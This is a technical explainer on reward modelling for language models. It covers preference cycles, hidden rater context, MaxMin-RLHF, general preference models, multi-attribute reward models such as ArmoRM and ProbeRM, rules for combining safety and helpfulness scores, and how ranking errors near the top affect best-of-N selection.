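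Xing attributes such patterns to limited attention. Raters spot some differences at a glance and miss others that matter just as much, so a nearly even split can mean that two responses are equally good or that the difference was hard to see. A developer cannot tell which from choices alone, no matter how many are collected. Even if the developer knew how much attention raters were paying, halving that attention would roughly quadruple the number of labels needed to tell which response is better.

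### When raters want different things

Pooled preferences can form a cycle even when every rater is perfectly consistent. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) gives an example with three people who rank the responses A > B > C, B > C > A, and C > A > B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the pooled data is a cycle with a 67% preference in every pair.

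A simple split in preferences is more common, and it passes the cycle test. If 60% of users prefer answer A and 40% prefer answer B, the reward model predicts the split exactly with a score gap of 0.41. But best-of-n selection still returns A whenever both answers are in the batch. If the base model writes the two answers equally often, best-of-4 returns B only when all four samples are B, about 6% of the time.

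Training on the same score can be gentler. In RLHF, the ideal trained model multiplies each response's original probability by e^(r/β), where β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*). With β = 1, the trained model would still give B 40% of the time, but with β = 0.1 it would give B less than 2% of the time.

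The pooled choices also don't show whether there are two groups, because they would look the same if every user had a 60% chance of choosing A. Raheja and Pochhi cite a proof that pairwise comparisons cannot identify hidden types of rater and that doing so requires rankings of three or more responses.

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater is or which instructions the rater had. They prove that when the data has hidden context, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that here means the average probability of beating the other responses. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a score function flexible enough to give each response any score. Borda count explains why the fit ranks B above A in Xing's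 example, where A wins 60% of its comparisons on average and B wins 64%.

Borda count can reverse the result of the 60–40 split. Suppose the majority ranks the answers A, B, C and the minority ranks them B, C, A. If raters compare only A and B, A wins. If they also compare each with C, A's average win rate is 60% and B's is 70%, because everyone prefers B to C. B now wins, even though nobody changed their mind about A and B and nobody ranks C first. This result is not obviously worse, since B is everyone's first or second choice.

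But it gives the majority a reason to lie. If they report A, C, B instead, B's average drops to 40% and A wins again. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters who want to influence a model could exploit this.

Borda count also does not account for how much a choice matters to each person. In the paper's example, a company asks students whether a college-admissions chatbot should mention the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Suppose 80% of the students have high incomes and find the information a small nuisance, worth −1 point, while it is worth 20 points to the rest. Mentioning the grant gains 3.2 points per student on average, but 80% of raters prefer the response without it, so that response gets the higher score. If the information were worth only 2 points to the low-income students, the average would be −0.4, but the raters would make the same choices. No method can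 distinguish the two situations from those choices alone. The fit does rank responses by average value in one important case, when the hidden differences affect every response in the same way, like independent noise.

The researchers tested the idea on Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data, in which raters judged some comparisons on helpfulness and others on harmlessness. When a model is trained on both sets, its training data doesn't show which criterion the rater used. The test pairs each had a safe and a harmful response to a "jailbreak", a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness comparisons scored the harmful response higher in 52.4% of pairs. One trained only on the harmlessness comparisons did so in 3.7% of pairs, but it was no better than chance at judging helpfulness. One trained on both did so in 25.1% of pairs and was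 68.2% accurate on helpfulness.

They then trained a model to return a range of possible scores for each response, with a wide range where the labels conflict. Ranking responses by the bottom of that range reduced the rate of choosing the harmful response to 13.4%, but lowered accuracy by two percentage points. The improvement came from the cautious ranking, since ranking by the same model's average score chose the harmful response 32.1% of the time.

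### The impossibility result in MaxMin-RLHF

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, prove a lower limit on how badly one pooled score must fit a group. Let η be the group's share of the raters, and let ε measure how distinctive its preferences are. With two groups, ε is the total variation distance between their preferences, so if 90% of one group and 30% of the other prefer A to B, ε for that pair is 0.6. The parameters of the pooled reward model then differ from those of a model fitted to the group alone by at least:

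ε(1 − η) / (4D)

Here D is the maximum size of the features the reward model uses. The limit rises as the group becomes smaller or more unusual.

The impossibility theorem extends this to a language model trained on the pooled score. It compares that model with one trained for the group alone, judging both by the group's own reward, and states that the shortfall is at least:

(λ / (64β²L)) × ε(1 − η) / D²

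Here β is the penalty strength, as before, λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the feature matrix, and L is a constant from the proof. The proof sketch squares the distance between the two reward models, which suggests that ε(1 − η) should be squared here too. Squaring it would reduce the guaranteed shortfall but not remove it.

The theorem assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, that rewards are linear functions of fixed features of limited size, and that training penalizes moving away from the original model. With more than two groups, ε must also be positive, which requires the group to stand out from the others in a particular way. Best-of-N involves no such training, so only the limit on the reward model's parameters applies.

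"Impossibility" is a strong word for this result, because the theorem compares the pooled model with one tailored to a single group. If two groups want opposite answers, no shared answer can satisfy both, however many reward models the developers train. The shortfall therefore comes partly from giving everyone the same answer and partly from using a single score.

One experiment used GPT-4 to simulate raters from two groups with different preferences, trained one scalar reward model on the mixed data, and varied the ratio of the groups.

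| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

At a ratio of only 2:1, the model predicted the minority's choices slightly less accurately than a coin flip would. Simulated raters probably follow their assigned preferences more strictly than people would, so accuracy may drop less sharply with real groups.

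Chakraborty and colleagues instead train one reward model per group, without knowing in advance which raters belong to which group. They assign each rater to the reward model that best predicts that rater's choices, refit each model to its raters, and repeat. With 60 simulated raters in two equal groups, the procedure sorted every rater correctly after four rounds. It works because the dataset records which choices came from the same person. Developers lose that information if they pool the labels anonymously.

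They then train the language model to raise the reward of whichever group is currently worst off. For one pair of groups, its answers beat the original model's in 57.5% and 60.0% of comparisons, compared with 56.0% and 52.0% when training used a single reward model fitted to equal amounts of data from both groups. The test used only 50 prompts, so differences of this size could easily be chance. The method also has to compare rewards across groups to decide which is worst off. Each group's choices determine its rewards only up to an added constant, and changing either constant can change which group counts as worst off.

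### Models that can represent a cycle

A general preference model predicts the outcome of a comparison without scoring each response separately. The simplest kind takes both responses as input and outputs the probability that the first wins. It can represent any pattern of preferences, but comparing every pair among 16 responses requires 120 evaluations, while a scalar model needs 16. Its prediction can also change when the two responses swap places.

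Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, avoid both problems by giving each response a short list of numbers, or vector. In the smallest version, each response is a point (a, b) on a plane, and the log-odds that response 1 beats response 2 are:

a₁b₂ − b₁a₂

Swapping the responses reverses the sign, so the two probabilities add up to 100%. If every response has the same b, the formula reduces to a difference between scores, which is the Bradley–Terry model. If three responses are evenly spaced around a circle, each one is preferred to the next. With a radius of 1, the log-odds for each pair are 0.87, which is a 70% preference. A radius of 0.68 reproduces the 60% cycle. The network processes each response once, and comparing them then takes only simple arithmetic. Larger versions combine several such planes, each with a weight that depends on the prompt.

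Representing a cycle still doesn't determine which response to return. Zhang and colleagues rate a response for training by averaging its log-odds of beating the other samples. In the 60% cycle, all three responses average zero, so they tie, as they did under the scalar model. Other methods look for a Nash equilibrium, a mixture of responses that no other mixture beats more than half the time. In this cycle, the equilibrium returns each response a third of the time, which is the same as breaking the tie at random.

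Another drawback is that a general preference model of fixed size cannot always represent a response that beats every member of a cycle, as Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*. In two dimensions, for example, a point beats only the points less than half a turn ahead of it. Three points spread evenly around a circle don't fit into half a turn, so no point can beat all three. Huang and colleagues therefore add an ordinary scalar score to the cyclic part of the model, so that a clearly better response can win on its score.

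General models may also need more labels. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) considers a toy case with ten responses in which a scalar score is correct. Each response appears in nine of the 45 pairs, and a scalar model can use all nine to estimate that response's score. A general model, which doesn't assume a scalar score, learns about each pair only from that pair's labels. With the same number of labels, its errors can be larger, and selection or training can exploit them.

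### What the experiments found

Zhang and colleagues built artificial preference cycles from a dataset that rates responses on several qualities. Their model predicted 100% of the preferences correctly, while the Bradley–Terry model predicted between 50.0% and 62.9%. A scalar score can get at most two of the three pairs in a cycle right, so 62.9% is close to the maximum of 66.7%, although Zhang and colleagues describe the Bradley–Terry results as random guessing.

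Results on ordinary data are much closer. Huang and colleagues trained all three kinds of model on the same roughly 80,000 comparisons, using two language models of different sizes. They tested the trained models on RewardBench 2, where a reward model mostly has to pick the best of four responses. The table gives average accuracy for the best setting of each kind.

| Reward model | Built on a 2-billion-parameter model | Built on an 8-billion-parameter model |
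|---|---|---|
| Scalar (Bradley–Terry) | 55.93% | 70.10% |
| General preference model | 56.40% | 70.08% |
| Scalar plus cyclic part | 57.63% | 70.95% |

The combined model's lead over the scalar one is 1.70 points at the smaller size and 0.85 at the larger. Part of that lead may be luck in choosing settings, since removing a component that the design calls for raised accuracy by 0.58 points in one version of the larger model. The extra numbers may also help the network learn. The gain probably doesn't come from representing cycles, because a test item with one right answer and three wrong ones contains no cycle.

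Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, report a much bigger difference in training. Their method, which uses a general preference model, reached a win rate of 56.51% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 41.92% for a standard reinforcement learning method with a scalar reward model of the same size. On this benchmark, a judge model compares answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, and these win rates are corrected to remove the advantage of longer answers.

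The type of reward model can't explain most of that gap. The same comparison includes two older training methods, each with reward models of two sizes. In all four cases, the general preference model scored 1.4 to 4.5 points lower than the scalar model on the corrected measure. It had higher uncorrected win rates, but the answers were longer. Umer and colleagues' method also puts each dimension of the preference on the same scale before combining them, and monitors training for signs that one dimension is dominating. Those changes are more likely to explain the improvement. These results don't show how well a general preference model would choose among finished responses from an unchanged base model.

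### How common real cycles are

The best evidence from human votes comes from Xing's analysis of Chatbot Arena, where users choose between answers from two anonymous models. After dropping ties and rarely compared pairs, Xing had 15,001 votes on 74 pairs among 32 models. The cyclic part, which no scores can reproduce, made up 4.2% of the variation in log-odds. Voting noise alone would produce 2.5% on average and would exceed 4.2% less than 1% of the time, so some of the cyclic part is real.

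It is also small, as the best scalar fit lost 0.0034 bits of information per comparison, or about 0.0013 after allowing for noise, compared with 0.029 bits in the 60% cycle. But Xing's cycles are between models, with votes pooled over many prompts and voters. Two models may switch rank between prompts because one is better at coding and the other at poetry, and a reward model that sees the prompt can account for that. Pooling could also hide cycles among the responses to a single prompt, which are the ones that would affect best-of-N.

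AI judges produce cycles too. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which covers long answers to questions, GPT-4o's judgments were cyclic in 4.7% of the testable sets of three answers, Llama 4's in 12.2% and Gemini 2.5's in 15.3%. Coin flips would give a cycle in 25% of complete sets. A single model's repeated choices can also form a cycle. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) describes how a mixture of competing preferences, each consistent on its own, can produce one, by the same mechanism that creates a cycle in the pooled choices of the three consistent people.

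*Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* (2024) treats most cycles as noise, because removing them improved response selection, model rankings and training. These improvements are good evidence that removing cycles is useful, but weaker evidence that the cycles were noise. A method that needs a ranking may work better without contradictory input even when the contradictions reflect real disagreement.

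*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* shows that, under the extreme assumption that raters rank responses at random, the chance of a cycle somewhere among the responses approaches 100% as the number of responses grows. With three raters and three responses, the chance is only 12 in 216, or 5.6%. Real raters share many standards, such as preferring a correct answer to a wrong one, which makes cycles rarer. A cycle among mediocre responses also doesn't affect best-of-N if some other response beats all of them.

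When the cyclic part is small, more elaborate methods gain little. Koriyama and Liang (2026) study two methods that train directly on pairwise preferences in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*. If those preferences are differences between scores, both methods give exactly the same result as training on the scores. If the preferences are close to such differences, the first step of each method is almost the same as training on how strongly each response is preferred, on average, to the original model's responses, and the cyclic part adds only a small correction after that.

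A scalar score is therefore a sensible default for a developer choosing among sampled responses, and hidden groups deserve more attention than cycles. If users split 60–40 between two answers, a general preference model would not help, because the scalar already predicts that split exactly. The developer would need to know something about the user that the prompt does not reveal.

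## Scoring several properties and combining them

A multi-property preference model scores each quality separately, so a developer can see that the friendly but wrong answer about warfarin scores high on helpfulness and low on safety, and can decide how much weight to give each quality. The developer can also adjust the weights to suit a particular user, such as one who prefers short answers. But best-of-N returns only one response, so the developer still has to combine the scores into one ranking.

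### From ratings to one output per property

Most multi-property models learn from ratings rather than comparisons. The best-known ratings come from HelpSteer, a dataset that Nvidia released in 2023. Its 200 US-based annotators rated responses from 0 to 4 on five attributes: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. HelpSteer2 followed with about 20,000 rated responses. A later dataset in the series, HelpSteer3-Preference, consists of comparisons.

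Converting ratings into comparisons loses information about how much better one response is than another. A pair rated 5 and 1 gets the same label as a pair rated 3 and 2, as Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) point out in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*.

Some attributes are good in some responses and bad in others. High verbosity, for example, is a fault in the answer to a yes-or-no question but may be a merit in a tutorial. Developers have to decide how to count such an attribute before they can use it to rank responses.

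Raters often disagree even when they are asked to score a named property. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang and colleagues analyzed a version of HelpSteer2 that keeps each rater's scores. The ratings of a single response spanned at least two points in 43.5% of cases for helpfulness and 42.0% for correctness, which sounds more objective.

A model trained on such ratings has the same design as a scalar reward model, except that it has one small output, or head, for each property. Training minimizes the squared error, added up over the properties:

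loss = Σ (predicted rating − actual rating)²

The best prediction under this loss is the average rating. If half the raters give a response 4 for helpfulness and half give it 0, the head learns to predict 2, a rating none of them gave. Training on ratings has an advantage over Bradley–Terry training because the ratings fix the scale. A Bradley–Terry score includes an arbitrary constant for each prompt, while a rating of 3 should mean the same on every prompt if the raters apply the scale consistently.

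### ArmoRM step by step

ArmoRM, the model that Wang and colleagues built in 2024, has 19 of these heads and produces its final score in five steps:

1. A language model with 8 billion parameters converts the prompt and response into a list of numbers, called features. The developers took this model from an existing Bradley–Terry reward model and left it unchanged.
2. Each of the 19 heads computes a predicted rating from the features, on a scale that runs from 0 to 1.
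3. The system subtracts a multiple of the verbosity score from every attribute score.
4. A small separate network, the gate, computes 19 weights from the features of the prompt alone. No weight is negative, and they sum to 1.
5. The final score is the weighted sum of the corrected attribute scores.

The 19 attributes come from eight datasets, and no response has a rating for all of them, so the training loss skips missing ratings. Some attributes cover the same quality. For example, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback both rate helpfulness, but HelpSteer used human raters and UltraFeedback used GPT-4, so the developers kept a separate helpfulness head for each. Only one head is specifically about safety, and the developers trained it on about 30,000 safe-or-unsafe labels.

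The third step is there because most of the attribute scores rose with verbosity. For each attribute i, the correction is:

corrected scoreᵢ = scoreᵢ − λᵢ × verbosity score

The developers chose each λ so that the corrected score was uncorrelated with verbosity across the UltraFeedback data. Suppose λ is 0.4 for helpfulness. A long answer with a helpfulness score of 0.80 and a verbosity score of 0.90 drops to 0.44, while a short one with scores of 0.70 and 0.30 drops only to 0.58 and moves ahead. The correction is at best right on average, because it subtracts as much from a long answer that needed the space as from a padded one.

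The model uses a gate because a fixed weight on safety would be too low for a dangerous request or too high for a math problem. The gate was trained on about a million comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss, while everything else stayed fixed. Gaps between scores on a 0-to-1 scale are small, so training multiplies them by an adjustable factor that starts at 100. With a factor of 100, a gap of 0.02 becomes 2, which corresponds to a predicted 88% chance that the higher-scoring response is preferred.

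A developer can inspect the gate's weights, but they are learned rather than set by hand. They are fitted to best predict which response raters preferred overall, so they reflect whatever trade-offs the raters in ten datasets made.

ArmoRM takes its features from a single-score Bradley–Terry model of the same size and was trained on additional ratings and comparisons. On RewardBench, an early test of pairwise accuracy, it scored 89.0%, compared with 83.6% for the Bradley–Terry model. It gained most on reasoning and difficult chat questions, and lost 2.5 points on easy chat. *Diffusion Reward Models* compares the two on six measures from five later benchmarks, where ArmoRM is ahead on only two measures and averages 62.3%, compared with 64.3% for the Bradley–Terry model.

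### Training one score and several scores together

Comparisons are easier to collect than good ratings on several attributes, so attribute heads often have too little data. *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains a Bradley–Terry head on comparisons and several attribute heads on ratings, all on one network. Training minimizes the sum of the two losses, and the comparisons and ratings can come from different prompts. A developer can then rank responses by the Bradley–Terry head, by the mean of the attribute heads, or by the mean of both. The plain mean of the attributes rewards verbosity as if more were always better.

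The main theorem states that a high Bradley–Terry score guarantees a minimum average attribute score. For every response:

average attribute score ≥ c × Bradley–Terry score − ε

Here c and ε are constants. The theorem assumes that the features are limited in size and vary in every direction, that training has converged, and that the features of winning responses tend to go with high ratings. Zhang and colleagues use it to explain why the Bradley–Terry head alone performed about as well as both kinds of head together.

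The guarantee is weak. The features are bounded, so both scores are too, and a large enough ε makes the inequality true for any two such scores. The theorem gives no reason to expect a small ε, and its assumptions even allow c to be zero. The minimum also applies only to the average, so a single response could still be very helpful and very unsafe. Under a second theorem, joint training reduces the error of both heads when data is plentiful, provided that the same features are right for both tasks.

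The experiments are better evidence. Zhang and colleagues tested the reward models out of distribution, on prompts from a different source than the models' training data. For the best-of-N test, a 2-billion-parameter language model wrote up to 405 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model served as the gold standard.

Among reward models built on the same 2-billion-parameter model, the jointly trained one did best. With GRM, an earlier method designed to resist over-optimization, the gold score of the selected response fell as N grew. Training a single-score model and an attribute model separately and averaging their scores did worse than using a plain single-score model, apparently because the attribute model was weak. With reward models built on a 7-billion-parameter model, neither GRM nor the plain single-score model showed clear over-optimization, but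 joint training still gave better results.

The paper's best-known claim is that a 7-billion-parameter version outperformed a 70-billion-parameter model on RewardBench, by 89.0% to 88.8%. Both learned from the HelpSteer2 ratings, but the smaller model also had 40,000 comparisons, which trained both the network and an ArmoRM-style gate. It was 3.7 points ahead on ordinary chat but behind on safety and reasoning. Even a narrow win over a model ten times its size is a good result, but it mostly shows how useful comparisons are. In the joint models with 2 billion parameters, the Bradley–Terry head scored 71.0% on RewardBench and the mean of the attribute heads scored 65.4%. With larger datasets, the gap widened to 72.8% against 63.6%.

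### Five scores learned from AI ratings

In *Multi-Head ProbeRM*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) used AI ratings because human ones were scarce. GPT-6.1-Sol wrote rubrics explaining the human choice in each of 70 pairs of responses, then condensed them into 25 criteria under five headings: accuracy, compliance with the request, clarity, coverage, and fidelity to the context. GPT-6.1-Sol and DeepSeek-4.1-flash each rated responses from 1 to 5 under every heading. The researchers trained a Bradley–Terry reward model, then used its features and 9,400 pairs of responses to train five heads, one per heading, to predict the average of the two ratings. The final score is the plain average of the five heads' outputs.

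The researchers also trained a version with a single head that predicts the average of the five ratings directly. The table gives average accuracy over four benchmarks.

| Version | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry score only | 61.25% | 62.46% |
| One head, trained on the average rating | 65.85% | 66.98% |
| Five heads, averaged afterward | 66.02% | 68.06% |

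Most of the improvement over the Bradley–Terry score appears with one head. Going from one head to five adds 0.17 points for the smaller model and 1.08 for the larger. The one-head version learns from the AI ratings and uses features from more layers of the network, and the table doesn't separate the effects of these two changes.

Mathematically, the difference should be small. If each head were an ordinary least-squares fit to the same features, averaging the five predictions would give the same result as fitting one head to predict the average. ProbeRM's heads are slightly nonlinear, and the researchers stopped training each one at a different point, so the two versions can differ a little.

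The extra heads add little computation because all five use the same features. The larger version took 1,997 seconds to score all four benchmarks, while single-score models of similar size took between 1,626 and 1,806 seconds.

### Whether the heads measure what their names say

A head called "correctness" predicts the correctness ratings that people or AI judges gave. Those ratings may depend on other qualities, and the head may rely on any features that correlate with the ratings.

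*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests whether reward models detect small errors when style varies. It has 1,327 prompts, each with a right and a wrong response in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. In one example, a reward model gave a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat a score of 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the sentence wrong but lowered the score only to 4.47, and a longer version with the same error scored 4.66.

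Liu and colleagues then plotted the correctness and verbosity scores from Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, a large Nvidia model with a separate head for each. If the correctness head measured correctness, right answers would score high on it at any length. This happened only on the safety questions. In math and code, the scores of right and wrong answers overlapped heavily. Many of the safety questions ask for something harmful, so the right response is a refusal and the wrong one contains the harmful material. That difference is easy to detect, and the correctness head may just be detecting harmful content.

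The overlap in the plot suggests that the head is of little use for best-of-N, and so does the model's accuracy on pairs, which is 59.8% in math and 59.4% in code, where guessing would give 50%. The overlap alone doesn't prove this, because best-of-N only compares responses to the same prompt. Scores could vary widely between easy and hard problems and still be highest for the right answer on each.

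*RM-Bench* also tested what appears to be the gold model from the joint model's out-of-distribution tests. It chose the right response only 35.3% of the time when the wrong one had the more elaborate style, so some of the rise in gold scores may reflect longer or better formatted responses.

Newer models do much better on this benchmark. Jia and colleagues list a score of 92.8% for Skywork-Reward-V2, a single-score model with 8 billion parameters, compared with 69.5% for Nemotron in 2024. Evidently, a reward model can detect small errors without a separate correctness head.

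The ProbeRM paper tested its heads more directly. A language model damaged each of 200 good responses in five ways, once for each heading, and human reviewers corrected the edits. The table shows how far three of the scores fell on the 1-to-5 scale after three kinds of damage.

| Damage to | Fall in accuracy score | Fall in compliance score | Fall in clarity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
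| Compliance | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.27 |
| Clarity | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.93 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the heads measure the properties they are named for, because each kind of damage lowered the matching score more than the other scores. But the accuracy score fell four times as far when the edits damaged clarity as when they damaged accuracy. The clarity edits may have been more severe, or may have made the facts hard to find. Either way, the accuracy head gave the inaccurate answers a higher average score than the unclear ones. The overall score fell by 0.73 for damaged clarity and by 0.10 for damaged accuracy, so best-of-N with this model would tend to select a clear answer with an error over an unclear but accurate one.

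### Rules for combining the scores

A developer could try to avoid trade-offs by discarding any response that another response beats on every property, but this seldom leaves only one. It would discard none of the four warfarin answers, because A scores highest on helpfulness, B on accuracy and C on safety, while D scores higher than A on safety and higher than B and C on helpfulness.

Discarding every response that another response beats on all properties helps less as the number of properties grows. With 16 responses and properties that vary independently, an average of 3.4 responses remain when there are two properties, 6.5 when there are three, and almost all 16 when there are 19, as in ArmoRM. Real properties overlap, so more responses would be discarded, but usually more than one would remain.

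Three responses to a different prompt have these scores for helpfulness and safety: A (0.9, 0.1), B (0.45, 0.45) and C (0.1, 0.9). Neither A nor C beats B on both properties. The table shows what several rules would return.

| Rule | A | B | C | Returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, 70% helpfulness | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.34 | A |
| Weighted sum, 50% helpfulness | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 | A or C |
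| Weighted sum, 30% helpfulness | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.66 | C |
| Lowest of the two scores | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.10 | B |
| Most helpful with safety of at least 0.4 | excluded | 0.45 | 0.10 | B |

B never has the highest weighted sum, whatever the weights. If helpfulness has weight w and safety has weight 1 − w, A scores 0.1 + 0.8w and C scores 0.9 − 0.8w. These add up to 1, so at least one is 0.5 or more, while B always scores 0.45.

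Choosing between A and C by flipping a coin would give an average of 0.5 for both helpfulness and safety, which is better than B on both, so a weighted sum ranks B below the coin flip. This may be reasonable for a developer who cares only about averages over many users. But with the coin flip, each user gets one response that is either dangerous or nearly useless, and a developer may well prefer to give everyone B.

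This holds even when the weights depend on the prompt. ArmoRM's gate gives all responses to a prompt the same weights, so selecting the highest-scoring response with a gate of this kind would return A on some prompts and C on others, but never B.

The minimum rule picks B because it ranks a response by its worst property. This suits cases where strength in one property can't make up for weakness in another. But because the rule ignores every other score, it would also choose B over a response with scores of 0.44 and 0.95, giving up a large gain in safety for 0.01 of helpfulness. With many heads, a single unreliable one could decide the result.

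A threshold suits a property that every response must have to some minimum degree, and the result depends on where the developer sets that minimum. If the minimum safety score were 0.05, the rule would return A, and if it were 0.5, it would return C. At 0.95 no response would qualify, so the developer also needs a fallback, such as a refusal. Small scoring errors matter near the threshold, because a response that scores 0.39 for safety is rejected no matter how helpful it is.

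The minimum rule also requires the scores to share a scale. Suppose a more lenient safety head gives A, B and C scores of 0.55, 0.725 and 0.95. The order of the scores and the relative sizes of the gaps between them are unchanged. But the lowest scores are now 0.55 for A, 0.45 for B and 0.10 for C, so the minimum rule returns A. A weighted sum could make up for this change with a different weight, but some other changes of scale can still affect its result. If the developer takes the square root of each original score before adding them, B wins with 1.34, against 1.26 for A and C.

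Heads trained on comparisons are especially problematic because their scores include an arbitrary constant, which can change which head's score is lowest or push a response past a fixed threshold. The constant doesn't change how a weighted sum ranks responses to the same prompt.

### Separate models for separate properties

Before reward models with multiple heads became common, two projects from 2023 used separate models to score helpfulness and safety. Both did so because the two goals can conflict, as they also do in Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data.

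For Llama 2, Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. It used the safety score if the prompt carried a safety flag or the response's safety score was below a cutoff, and the helpfulness score otherwise. With a cutoff between 0.1 and 0.45, this rule chooses B from A, B and C on an unflagged prompt, because A gets its safety score of 0.1 and C gets its helpfulness score of 0.1. On a flagged prompt, it chooses C, which has the highest safety score.

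Safe RLHF, from researchers at Peking University, paired a reward model for helpfulness with a "cost" model for harm. Training raised helpfulness while keeping the average harm score below a limit, automatically giving harm more weight when the average was too high. A limit on the average still allows individual responses to exceed it. A language model that gave A half the time and C half the time would have an average safety score of 0.5, which would satisfy a minimum average of 0.45 even though half of its responses were dangerous. Best-of-N can apply the limit to each response instead.

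Researchers still use separate models when the properties differ a lot. In *LexReward*, Cai, Dai and colleagues (2026) trained three reward models for legal writing in Chinese, one each for style, legal content and reasoning. Running three models takes about three times the computation of running one, so the researchers also merged the three by adding up the changes training made to each. The merged model returns a single score. It recognized authentic legal style with 69.75% accuracy, down from 81.75% for the style model, but it nearly matched the content model on legal content.

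The specialists did not always do best. In the test of selecting among five responses for legal content, a general single-score model from the Skywork series scored 68.04 and the specialist scored 66.32. General training on many comparisons can apparently help more than building a reward model for the property in question.

### Combining verdicts instead of scores

Rubric systems can compare two responses on each criterion and combine the verdicts afterward. In the system that Jia and colleagues built, the judge gives a verdict from −2 to 2 on each criterion, depending on which response is better and by how much. Code outside the judge then computes a weighted average:

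preference = Σ (weight × verdict) / Σ weight

Programs check simple requirements, such as a word limit. The developer can penalize a response that fails a check or reject it.

Helpfulness and safety still trade off against each other, because the last step is a weighted average. Suppose the judge gives A +1 for helpfulness and −1 for safety when comparing it with B, and gives B the same scores when comparing it with C. The criterion with more weight decides each comparison, so B loses to either A or C unless the weights are equal, in which case it ties with both. But if the judge considers A dangerous enough to score −2 for safety, B beats A with equal weights. B also beats C if C's unhelpfulness scores −2. Part of the trade-off is then in the size of the scores, where it is harder to see than in the weights.

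The judge also writes new criteria and weights for each pair, so comparing every pair could produce a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. In training, Jia and colleagues avoid this by comparing each response with one reference response from the same batch, which gives every response a score.

The criteria partly come from overall preferences. The judge follows written guidelines, which the developers refined by keeping the edits that best predicted human choices in about 2,000 pairs. Restoring the original guidelines lowered accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 90.7% to 85.4%. As with ArmoRM's gate, anyone can read the refined guidelines, but they reflect the trade-offs in the raters' choices.

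With a 235-billion-parameter judge, the system averaged 89.4% over four benchmarks. The best open single-score model, which is far smaller, averaged 84.3%. On *RM-Bench* the system led by only 0.2 points, 93.0% to 92.8%. A fairer comparison uses the same 8-billion-parameter model for both methods.

| Benchmark | Rubric system | Single-score model |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | 92.4% | 82.6% |
| JudgeBench | 89.5% | 73.4% |
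| RewardBench 2 | 75.1% | 78.2% |
| PPE Preference (Chinese part) | 73.5% | 76.4% |

The rubric system is far ahead on the first two benchmarks, which mostly test whether a model can distinguish right answers from wrong ones. It is slightly behind on the other two. The last one measures agreement with human preferences, which is closest to what a conventional reward model learns to predict. The rubric system also uses much more computation, partly because the researchers ran each comparison in both orders.

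### When a single score does as well

If the developer doesn't expect to change the weights, one head can learn the combined rating directly. ProbeRM's smaller model lost only 0.17 points this way. A single score also works as well as several when the properties rise and fall together, because any sensible rule for combining them then picks the same response.

A single score can do better when comparisons are plentiful and good ratings are scarce, as the Bradley–Terry head did in the smaller joint models. Even with plenty of ratings, separate scores may add little. *Diffusion Reward Models* describes two versions of one design. The version with 19 attributes and about 569,000 rated responses averaged 66.2% on six measures, and the version with one score and 273,000 comparisons averaged 65.8% on the same six.

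These benchmarks mostly test whether a model can predict one fixed ranking, so they can't show the main advantage of separate scores, that developers can alter the ranking by changing the weights. A company could use the same model for a children's tutor and a tool for security researchers by weighting safety differently, without collecting new judgments for each. Changing that trade-off in a single-score model requires retraining. Separate scores can also help a developer see why a bad response won, but only if each head measures the property it is named for, which is least certain in math and code.

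## Testing a reward model before relying on it

A developer who plans to select responses with a reward model needs to know how good the selected responses will be. Developers most often publish pairwise accuracy, which is easy to measure but averages over all kinds of pairs. Best-of-N, however, depends on how the model ranks the few responses it scores highest.

### Errors near the top of the ranking

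Suppose the quality of a base model's responses to a prompt is spread evenly from worst to best. One reward model ranks them correctly, except that it reverses the order of the best fifth. Another reverses only the worst fifth. Each model gets a pair wrong only when both responses are in the fifth it reverses, which happens for 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, of pairs. Both therefore have a pairwise accuracy of 96%.

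The table shows the average quality of the response that best-of-N returns, as a percentile of everything the base model might write.

| Samples | Errors in the best fifth | Errors in the worst fifth | Perfect reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 4 | 79 | 80 | 80 |
| 16 | 85 | 94 | 94 |
| 100 | 81 | 99 | 99 |

The first model does worse with 100 samples than with 16. It gives its highest scores to responses just above the 80th percentile, and a large batch almost always contains such a response.

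*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses reversals like these to study reinforcement learning, which also favors the highest-scored responses. In the paper's calculations, errors among those responses did little harm while the trained model stayed close to the original, but the trained model's win rate collapsed as it moved further away. A reward model that ranked only the best 10% of responses correctly soon came close to the best possible result.

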